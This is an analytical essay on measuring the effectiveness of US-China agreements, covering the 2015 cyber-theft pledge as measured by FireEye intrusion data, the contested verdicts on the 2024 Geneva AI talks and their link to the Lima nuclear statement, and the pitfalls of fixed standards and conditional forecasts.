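Oran Young, a scholar of environmental agreements, is the score's best-known critic. In *Inferences and Indices* (2001), he judged that attempts to measure how effective such agreements are had so far produced only modest results. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal set out his objections and replied to them in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*. Young thought the theory behind the no-agreement figure described a world in which countries don't coordinate at all. Any agreement looks better when compared with that worst case. He also complained that the theory left out technology, economics and population, which change the outcome regardless of diplomacy. And he doubted that experts or databases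 could supply good estimates of the costs involved.

The 72-hour figure for the channel may assume that American and Chinese officials would simply wait, when they would call an embassy or a company they knew. Even without diplomacy, better monitoring software could halve the time it takes to confirm an incident. Young also pointed out that the score counts only visible behaviour and misses what people learn. If two engineers came to understand each other's systems, the score would not rise until they confirmed an incident faster.

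Hovi and colleagues conceded that accurate estimates of the no-agreement case are often very hard to make. Their main defence was that nobody had offered anything better. They also argued that a wrong guess does less harm in comparisons over time, provided the error stays about the same. In the example, if confirmation falls from 24 hours to 12 the next year, the score rises from 0.69 to 0.86 on the first guess and from 0.21 to 0.64 on the second, so both experts agree that things improved. This argument is fair, but it holds only if the no-channel time stays about the same. In AI it probably won't, because the tools for tracing an agent are changing as fast as the agents.

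Young (2003), in *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, praised the approach as a concept but thought the revised version did not solve the basic problems with the no-agreement outcome and the optimum. For AI talks, where even the actual figure would usually be secret, he seems right that the number can't be relied on heavily. The formula is still useful because it makes people state their guess about what would have happened without the talks.

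### The 2015 agreement on commercial cyber theft

These methods can be tried with real numbers on one US–China agreement. On 25 September 2015, at the White House, Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to gain a commercial advantage. As with the AI commitments, both leaders made the promise, it concerned software that leaves little trace, and outsiders couldn't inspect either side's compliance.

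Nine months later the American security company FireEye published *Redline Drawn* (2016), the first detailed study of what had happened since. The study reviewed 72 groups of hackers that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It identified 262 network compromises, meaning successful remote entries into a victim's network, between early 2013 and mid-2016. Of these, 182 were in the United States and the rest were in 25 other countries.

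Monthly intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a 90% drop in two years and said security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its pledge.

The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met, so someone who knew only the date of the agreement and the figure for May 2016 would overestimate the agreement's effect. FireEye counted the agreement as one of several large changes that had begun years earlier, rather than as a turning point. Sanger (2016), in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*, wrote that American intelligence officials largely agreed with the study about the reasons for the change.

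#### Did the agreement speed up the decline?

The decline began a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't have started it. It could still have made the decline faster or deeper. To check, one can extend the pre-agreement trend and see whether the later figures fall below it.

Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low* (2016) puts the level after the agreement at about ten attacks a month. Taking that as the figure for September 2015, the monthly count had fallen from 70 to 10, a factor of seven, in 17 months. If it had gone on falling at the same proportional rate for the eight months to May 2016, it would have reached

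10 × (1/7)^(8/17) ≈ 4.

The actual number was fewer than five. On these figures, the old trend explains the later decline by itself.

This is a rough calculation from a few numbers in press reports, and such declines don't necessarily proceed at a constant rate. Without the agreement, the fall might have levelled off at ten a month. If we take the actual figure for May 2016 as 4 and the best attainable as 0, the effectiveness score depends entirely on whether the decline would have continued at a constant rate or levelled off.

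| What would have happened without the agreement | Monthly intrusions, May 2016 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking stays at its April 2014 level | 70 | 0.94 |
| Hacking stays at its September 2015 level | 10 | 0.60 |
| The earlier decline continues | 4 | 0 |

FireEye's data rule out the first row, because hacking had already fallen. Choosing between the other two requires knowing why it fell.

FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit in September 2015 and thought Beijing might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity during the meeting. If so, diplomacy had an effect before anything was signed and caused some of the fall to ten a month, which means the trend line understates the agreement's effect.

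#### The rival explanations

| Explanation | Main dates | Could it have started the decline in mid-2014? |
|---|---|---|
| Public exposure of Chinese hacking | FireEye's report on a PLA hacking unit, February 2013 | Possibly, with a delay |
| Indictments | Five PLA officers, May 2014 | Yes |
| Threatened sanctions | Executive order, April 2015; press reports of planned sanctions, August and September 2015 | No |
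| Xi's reforms of the military and the campaign against corruption | From 2013, with the main reorganisation on 31 December 2015 | Yes, but only the earlier steps |
| Stealthier methods | Varied by group | Yes, as a fall in what investigators could see |
| The agreement | September 2015 | No |

The indictments best fit the timing of the decline. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with commercial cyber espionage, its first such charges against a foreign government's personnel, and the decline began within weeks or months. The timing is only suggestive, since nothing published shows a Chinese official calling off an operation because of the charges. FireEye said only that American measures "may have prompted" Beijing to reconsider.

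Public exposure alone explains the drop in intrusions less well. More than a year after the 2013 report on the PLA unit, there were still over 70 intrusions a month. Exposure may have contributed indirectly, since FireEye thought the publicity gave the American government the political support to confront China.

Xi's reforms are harder to date. From 2013 he was punishing officials who used state resources for their own purposes, which could include military hackers who stole for private customers, and in February 2014 he took charge of a new central body for internet security. Both steps came early enough to help explain the decline from its start. The large reorganisation that put military cyber operations under a new Strategic Support Force came three months after the agreement, so it can explain at most the end of the decline. If the reforms were the main cause, the units under the tightest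 state control should have changed most. FireEye thought the effect of the reforms probably varied with how closely a group was tied to the government, but it published no breakdown to test this.

If the hackers had switched to stealthier methods, some or all of the apparent decline would not be real, because FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, mostly through its own customers and investigations. The blog emptywheel objected that the company gave no detail about where the decline had occurred, and that its totals might rise as victims discovered hacks that had begun months or years earlier. Such delays in discovery exaggerate the end of the decline more than its beginning, because investigators had had two years to find the intrusions of April 2014 but only weeks to find those of May 2016.

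FireEye found no coordinated change in how the groups worked, which counts against this explanation. One group used the same tools and infrastructure against chemical companies from mid-2014 to June 2016. Another replaced its tools late in 2014, after a report exposed one of them. So some hackers became harder to detect, but apparently not because of a common order. FireEye concluded that the threat had become "less voluminous but more focused, calculated".

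The count also doesn't match the promise very well. The agreement covered theft for commercial advantage, but FireEye counted all successful intrusions, including ordinary spying, which the two presidents had not forbidden. FireEye admitted that commercial theft and spying are often impossible to separate, for example when hackers take navigation technology that an airline or an air force could use. Its list of ten corporate cases from after the agreement may be more informative. In several, the hackers had collected passwords, installed back doors or packed up files, but FireEye didn't report seeing company files leave the network in any of the ten. The hackers may have been technically keeping the promise, or they may have finished before the investigators arrived.

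#### Later accusations

According to NDTV, an unnamed Obama administration official said in June 2016 that the government was not ready to declare that China was fully complying, though he thought a second round of talks on the details had gone well.

In December 2018, under Trump's first administration, the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers whom it linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. American officials said publicly that the hacking campaign violated the 2015 commitment. The officers charged in 2014 had belonged to the PLA. This difference is consistent with some of the hacking having moved from the armed forces to a more careful agency, which would fit both the reorganisation and the stealth explanation.

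The accusations don't show that the agreement had no effect in its first two years, because it may have restrained hacking for a while and then stopped doing so. By 2018 the two countries were also in a trade war, and worse relations could have caused both the hacking and US officials' readiness to complain about it.

#### What survives

The indictments and the early part of Xi's reforms could each have started the decline, and there is no strong evidence against either. They came within months of each other, so the data can't separate their effects. Stealth may still explain part of the decline, and the later charges make it more likely that some theft continued undetected. The threat of sanctions can't explain how the decline began, but it may explain the drop before the summit and perhaps the agreement itself. The agreement may have contributed from the autumn of 2015 onwards, but there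 is little evidence either way.

Fearon's rule for weighing two causes gives one more reason to rank the agreement below the other pressures. The rule is to compare two imagined worlds, each with one cause present and the other missing. The period from mid-2014 to September 2015 resembled one of these worlds, with indictments and reforms but no agreement, and most of the eventual drop in hacking happened then. Nobody has observed the other, an agreement without any pressure, but a promise alone seems unlikely to have reduced hacking as much.

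What would have happened without the agreement is a sensible question, but it is hard to answer. In the weeks before the summit, the US government was reportedly preparing sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals. If the talks had failed, it might well have imposed them, and the sanctions could also have reduced hacking, or provoked more of it. Because the agreement was partly an alternative to the sanctions, an analyst can't assume that they would have remained a threat without it.

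The case was still much easier to judge than the AI talks will be. FireEye had been counting intrusions for more than two and a half years before the agreement, and without those earlier counts nobody could have known that the decline began before the agreement did. No comparable public count exists for AI agents that cross from one country's networks into the other's. A researcher who started one now would have at least a short baseline before the incident channel opens.

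### Causing and contributing

In June 2016, Kevin Mandia of FireEye was asked why the decline had happened. He mentioned several reasons, including the threat of sanctions, and told reporters, as NDTV quoted him, "They all contributed to a positive result." This is a weaker claim than saying that the agreement caused the decline. Talks cause a change, in the strong sense, only if it would not have happened without them, but they can contribute to it just by making it more likely, earlier, larger or longer-lasting.

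The weaker claim, that the talks contributed, can become too easy to make. Fearon uses Pascal's joke that history would have gone differently if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter to show that almost any earlier event can count as necessary for a later one. If Trump's aircraft had broken down on the way to Beijing in May 2026, there might have been no dialogue that September, but nobody would call the aircraft's working engines a cause of the incident channel. Fearon proposes asking whether the supposed cause made the outcome noticeably more probable than the many other things that could have followed. A claim that the talks contributed should at least name the step they affected and the direction of the effect.

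For deciding whether to go on talking, a modest contribution is often enough. Let *q* be the chance that another year of talks contributes something useful, *B* the value of that contribution and *K* the cost of the talks. It is worth continuing if

*q* × *B* > *K*.

Suppose a year of meetings and staff costs $5 million and a useful contribution, such as clearing up one misunderstanding a day sooner, is worth $200 million. The talks pay for themselves if the chance of such a contribution is above 2.5%. One can believe the chance is that high without proof that the talks changed Chinese or American conduct in 2026. A critic would have to argue that the chance is below 2.5% or that the talks do harm.

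The threshold rises quickly once talks cost more than travel and salaries. If one government had to relax a chip rule that it valued at $150 million to keep the dialogue going, the chance of a useful contribution would have to exceed 77.5%, and the government would need much better evidence than a plausible story. The threshold also rises if talks replace a measure that works. If American officials in 2016 had credited the agreement with the whole decline, they might have concluded that they could stop indicting hackers, even though indictments may have been more effective than the agreement.

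## Why verdicts on the 2024 talks differ

The Geneva session of 14 May 2024 was the only round of official AI talks during Biden's presidency. People still disagree about whether it was a failure, a useful precedent or the origin of the Lima statement. They mostly agree on what happened in the room, so their disagreement seems to come more from how they judged the meeting than from the facts.

### The Geneva meeting

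Roughly nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to a Bloomberg report in The Japan Times. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology, led the American team, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, according to the Chinese readout, which the newsletter Geopolitechs reproduced. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry or armed forces.

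The two sides issued no joint statement. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) noted that Watson didn't specify the misuse. China's foreign ministry also called the talks constructive, but it objected to American "restrictions and pressure" on Chinese AI and wanted the United Nations to lead on global rules. Both governments spoke warmly of further communication but announced no date for it. Neither readout mentions nuclear weapons or any other military use of AI.

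*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four attendees who said the Americans arrived with high hopes and quickly lost them. The Chinese delegates treated worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024) reports that they wanted Washington to reverse its limits on technology transfers and suggested joint research projects. American officials had already told reporters that US policies were not up for negotiation (CNBC Africa, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*), so China's main request had no chance of being granted.

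In the Bloomberg report, which is more positive, both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a computer starting a nuclear war. Both accounts can be true, because an official may fear a launch caused by faulty software and still regard AI escaping human control as science fiction.

### The verdicts

The earliest verdicts were mild. A week after the meeting, Manoj Harjani wrote in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (RSIS, Singapore, 2024) that the talks were "not aimed at any substantive outcomes" but had "set an important precedent". A commentary in Geopolitechs called them a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" but still considered them a success because relations were so tense.

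Chinese official media agreed that the meeting was a good sign. Xu and Yang's China Daily article *Talks open window for cooperation* (2024) described it as a new platform for the two countries to learn from each other's rules. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) quoted scholars who praised China's sense of responsibility and blamed US restrictions for holding back cooperation.

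By 2026 the verdicts were further apart. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Sullivan admitted that Geneva "didn't produce any significant results", but thought it an important step because it happened at all and the two sides identified risks that needed more work. In May, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment wrote in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that it had "failed to deliver meaningful progress". The same month Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, wrote in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that the 2024 dialogue had "produced an agreement later that year" on human control of nuclear weapons. Center, who attended the talks, said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Americans took their mandate seriously while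 the Chinese "decided to play for geopolitical advantage".

| Verdict | What it mostly rests on | What would be most likely to change it |
|---|---|---|
| RSIS, May 2024: a precedent | Low expectations | Years without another session |
| Global Times, May 2024: a good sign, spoiled by Washington | Loyalty to one side | Probably nothing |
| Sullivan, January 2026: no significant results, but an important step | Counting a meeting as an achievement | Proof that the meeting led nowhere |
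| Singer, May 2026: a failure | Asking for progress on extreme risks | Proof that Lima came out of Geneva |
| Concordia AI, May 2026: it produced Lima | Crediting Geneva with Lima | Proof that Lima had a separate origin |
| Center, September 2026: China played for advantage | What he saw as one side's negotiator | Minutes, or a Chinese delegate's account |

### What people expected

Harjani and Singer judged the talks by different standards, though they don't disagree about any fact in the readouts. Harjani compared the result with what the governments had promised, and they had promised nothing. Capelouto (2024), in *US and China's AI talks likely won't result in any deals*, reported the day before the talks that American officials expected no joint statement and no "deliverables". Singer compared the result with what he thinks talks should do, which is help both countries manage the worst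 risks.

Some officials ruled out results, but another told reporters that Washington hoped to explore whether some rules could be "embraced by all countries", as TechCentral reported. Officials also suggested that they would describe American methods for reducing risk, such as voluntary commitments by companies and safety tests (Keaten 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*). Together with the high hopes that participants later described, this suggests that the Americans wanted more from the talks than they admitted. Diplomats have good reason to lower expectations in public, because a meeting can't publicly fail if they promised nothing from it. Outsiders who judge the talks by those lowered expectations will tend to be too generous.

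Singer writes that the talks failed because the Americans brought technical experts while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Brookings gives much the same explanation. The published lists only partly support it, because the Chinese team included the internet regulator and two technical ministries, while a White House official and a State Department envoy led the American team. Who led the Chinese side may have mattered more. The Geopolitechs commentary notes that Beijing put its North America department in charge instead of the arms control department, which normally negotiates on AI governance. It concludes that Beijing saw the session mainly as part of its relations with Washington.

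### When people judged, and what they knew

*U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* quotes Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, who told the Associated Press in 2024 that the "real verdict" on the talks would be "whether they continue into the future". By that test, the verdict has depended on when it was made. The Geopolitechs commentary expected a second session, while Harjani warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. Harjani's warning looked like the better forecast for two years, until officials met again in September 2026.

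The new session isn't much evidence that Geneva worked, though, because talks can pass Toner's test as a result of something that happened long after they ended. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue and that they hadn't seemed particularly interested. The newspaper attributes their change of mind to alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring of 2026.

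Verdicts also depend on access to the talks. Harjani was writing from the readouts, and people who attended have mostly been harsher. Their verdicts deserve extra weight, since readouts leave out the dull or unpleasant parts of a meeting. However, the delegates who have spoken by name are American, and no Chinese delegate seems to have publicly added to the official account. A Chinese participant might say that the Americans wanted to discuss distant dangers but refused to discuss measures that were hurting Chinese companies that week.

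Support for further talks doesn't reliably predict how someone judges Geneva. Singer and Concordia AI both hoped in May 2026 that a new dialogue would do better, but they gave opposite verdicts on the old one. Singer's negative verdict supported his argument that a conversation which had been impossible in 2024 had become possible. For Concordia AI, an early success showed that the new talks might achieve more. People's own stake seems to be a better guide to whom they blame. Center blames the Chinese delegation, and Global Times blames Washington. Sullivan had helped set up the talks, so his admission that they produced nothing significant is more believable than praise from him would be.

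Some former officials judge talks by what Washington learns. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported their view that talks give valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They were discussing the renewed dialogue, but by their standard even the frustrating 2024 meeting in Geneva could have been worthwhile, because the Americans learned that the Chinese officials responsible for the relationship considered runaway AI an academic subject. With that as a baseline, Center could say in 2026 that more Chinese researchers took the risks seriously and that China's leaders talked about them a little more openly.

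### Did Geneva lead to Lima?

The biggest disagreement is over whether the Geneva talks produced the statement on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi endorsed in Lima six months later. If they did, Singer's verdict is hard to defend, since China had never made such a statement; otherwise, the talks produced only a day of conversation.

Some evidence beyond the order of events suggests a link. Both delegations apparently said in Geneva that they feared a computer could trigger a nuclear war, and Sullivan says the session identified areas for further work, which could include this one. Officials could also have taken the subject from Geneva to their leaders, because the people closest to the two presidents on foreign policy both had staff at the talks. Chhabra worked for Sullivan at the National Security Council, and the Chinese party's foreign affairs office, which is run by Foreign Minister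 Wang Yi, had also sent someone.

But the idea of keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons predates the Geneva talks. In 2023 Sullivan announced that the White House would seek a global accord against letting AI authorise the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision loop (Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*). Around the California summit that November, Breaking Defense saw signs that China was receptive to renouncing AI control of nuclear weapons. Harjani noted that in early May 2024, before the Geneva talks, a State Department official publicly urged China to match the American promise.

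Sullivan has also given two figures for how long the negotiation took. In January 2026 he wrote that the sentence had needed "more than a year of negotiation", but in February he said "nearly a year" in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026). Counting back from 16 November 2024, the negotiation began at or before the California summit by the first figure, and around the turn of the year by the second. Either way, it was months old when the delegations met in Geneva, so Geneva can't have started it unless Sullivan was misremembering by about half a year. "Produced" is therefore too strong a word for Geneva's role.

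The Geneva meeting may still have helped a negotiation already under way, but its details don't suggest that it helped much. Nobody on either published list came from a defence ministry, and Yang's department doesn't handle arms control. According to Capelouto, the White House had indicated that AI's role in nuclear arsenals was probably off the agenda. The official in CNBC Africa's report was less definite and expected to discuss "the full range of risks". But Brookings describes the meeting as focused on military applications, without giving a source. Neither readout supports that description, though the readouts could have left the subject out.

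China's reasons for hesitating also seem to be matters for its leaders. Sullivan writes that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing with Washington would put some distance between Beijing and Moscow. A department head responsible for North America could hardly have settled that in an afternoon. And if the reporter who questioned Sullivan in Lima had the dates right, China turned down the Seoul document some months after Geneva. That refusal weakens the case that China's position changed in May, though China may have been willing to tell Biden something it wouldn't sign alongside other countries.

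On PBS, Sullivan said that he and his Chinese counterpart prepared the proposal for AI talks in a series of high-level meetings, and that their presidents then approved it. The Geneva session came out of that channel. The nuclear sentence probably did too, since Sullivan describes its negotiation from the inside. According to the White House transcript, when he presented the sentence to reporters in Lima, he traced the two countries' work on AI safety to the California summit and didn't credit Geneva. If the sentence did come out of the same channel, Geneva and Lima were both results of the advisers' effort, and the Lima sentence would have followed Geneva even if Geneva had contributed nothing to it.

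Ideas could also have reached Beijing through unofficial contacts. In the same week as the Geneva session, American and Chinese experts with close government ties held their own AI talks in Thailand (DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024)). Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* describes four meetings on AI in nuclear command between experts from the five recognised nuclear powers. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2024) mentioned calls for those five governments to take up the subject themselves. Some people expected more from such contacts than from the official talks, which faced serious political constraints, according to Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*.

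On this evidence, the Geneva talks probably contributed little at most to the sentence the two presidents agreed on in Lima, and the presidents might well have agreed on it without them. A few documents could overturn that judgement.

| Evidence | If Geneva mattered | If Lima had a separate origin |
|---|---|---|
| Dated drafts of the nuclear sentence | China's objections shrink in the weeks after 14 May | The drafts barely change until the autumn |
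| American instructions for Geneva | Raise the sentence and ask for a reply | Leave nuclear weapons to Sullivan's channel |
| Notes of the meeting | Yang's team discusses the wording | The subject comes up only in general remarks |
| The paper that sought Xi's approval | Refers to the Geneva discussion | Refers to Wang Yi's talks, or to Russia |

The drafts would be the best evidence, because they could show that China's position changed, and when, without relying on anyone's memory. Without them, somebody could ask Chhabra or Center whether the sentence came up in those seven hours. If Center said it didn't, that would be fairly convincing, since he led the delegation and presumably wants it to have achieved something. Confirmation that it came up would not show whether it changed any minds in Beijing.

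### Setting the standard beforehand

This argument would have been much shorter if someone had written down in April 2024 what would count as success, because people who choose a standard afterward can hardly avoid choosing one that supports what they already think.

Washington did publish an aim before the Geneva talks, but its example shows that a published aim can be of little use for judging success. On 13 May 2024 the White House announced that the two governments would "exchange views" on the risks of advanced AI. Two days later Watson reported that they had exchanged perspectives. The talks fully met the published aim, but so would almost any meeting in which both delegations spoke.

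Toner's test is more demanding, but it needs a deadline. Geneva fails with a one-year limit but passes with a three-year limit if the September 2026 session counts as a continuation. He Yadong called that session the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, so someone could argue that it began a new series. Whoever sets a test should state in advance what counts as passing and who decides. The 2026 dialogue already needs a judge, because both governments said officials would meet again in November and it is still unclear whether they did.

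A usable set of standards for the next year of the dialogue might look like this:

- By the end of March 2027, both governments publish the same definition of an AI incident.
- Within a week of each session, both confirm that it took place and name the agencies that attended.
- By the end of June, each government names an office that companies must tell when an agent gets into a foreign system.
- By the end of the year, each delegation can describe the other's main fears about AI in terms that the other accepts as accurate.

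The last item comes from a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review, which suggested that success should mean giving each side "enough visibility into what the other fears about AI's capabilities". To test this, each delegation could write a one-page description of the other's fears and have the other correct it. They could keep the pages secret and publish only whether both sides had accepted them. The 2024 Geneva talks would probably have failed this test, since the Americans' main fear struck the Chinese as academic.

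Finding a judge is harder, because neither government can credibly assess its own work and neither is likely to accept the other's scholars. One candidate might be Singapore, which Harjani described as a trusted go-between on AI governance, and another might be an international body. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, 22 political leaders called in September 2026 for governments to build common AI standards and for the UN to consider a body that could verify compliance. The United States and China didn't sign. An outside judge without access to the meetings could rule on the first three items above but would have to take the governments' word on the fourth.

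Fixed standards also have drawbacks. Negotiators who must publish a definition by March may agree on one too vague to be useful, and governments that help to write the list will favour things they already planned to do. The list can also leave out whatever turns out to matter, although it need not have left out China's endorsement in Lima of human control of nuclear weapons. On the day of the Geneva meeting, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security called such control "a low bar to clear" (Keaten). A list written that morning could easily have included "China endorses human control of nuclear weapons by the end of 2024". China would have met that standard in November, but people would still disagree about whether the Geneva meeting contributed to the endorsement.

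### Forecasts with and without talks

Forecasts might seem to get around that problem. Before a session, an organiser asks forecasters how likely some harm is if the talks go ahead and if they don't. For the 2026 dialogue, the harm could be either government publicly accusing the other of an AI-enabled attack on its infrastructure by the end of 2027. Forecasters would estimate its likelihood if officials hold at least two more sessions by then, and again if they don't. The difference between the two answers looks like an estimate of what the talks achieve.

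A difference between forecasts with and without talks doesn't measure the talks' effect, because forecasters know that governments mostly talk when relations are good. For example, suppose a forecaster thinks that talks have no effect. She puts the probability of good relations at 60%, and the probability of talks at 90% if relations are good and 20% if they are bad. She puts the chance of an accusation at 2% with good relations and 10% with bad ones, whether or not talks take place.

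Talks then happen with a probability of

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62,

and in 0.54/0.62, or 87%, of those cases relations are good. Her two forecasts are

P(accusation | talks) = 0.87 × 2% + 0.13 × 10% ≈ 3%,

P(accusation | no talks) = 0.16 × 2% + 0.84 × 10% ≈ 9%.

An honest forecaster who thinks the talks are useless would thus publish numbers implying that the talks cut the danger by about two thirds. Averaging the forecasts of a thousand people like her wouldn't correct this.

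The organiser could ask narrower questions, for example by adding to both versions that the trade truce is still in force. If the forecaster treats the truce as a sign of good relations, her two answers move closer together. They would become equal only if the added condition covered everything that affects both the talks and the danger, and nobody can list all of that. A forecaster asked in April 2024 whether there would be a nuclear statement by the end of the year would have had the same problem. She should have thought the statement more likely if the Geneva session went ahead, simply because both depended on the advisers' channel staying open.

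Half of the forecasts also can't be checked. If the sessions take place, the organiser can score the forecasts that assumed them but has to void the ones that assumed no talks. A forecaster who wanted to make the talks look valuable could put 40% in the voided half without hurting their score.

Forecasts would come closer to measuring the effect of a session if something unrelated to politics decided whether it happened. For example, a typhoon might close the airport on the day the Chinese delegation is due to leave, at a time when relations are steady. If forecasters then raise their estimate of the probability of an accusation from 3% to 3.5%, they think the session would have lowered that probability by roughly half a percentage point. However, the officials would probably just meet the following week.
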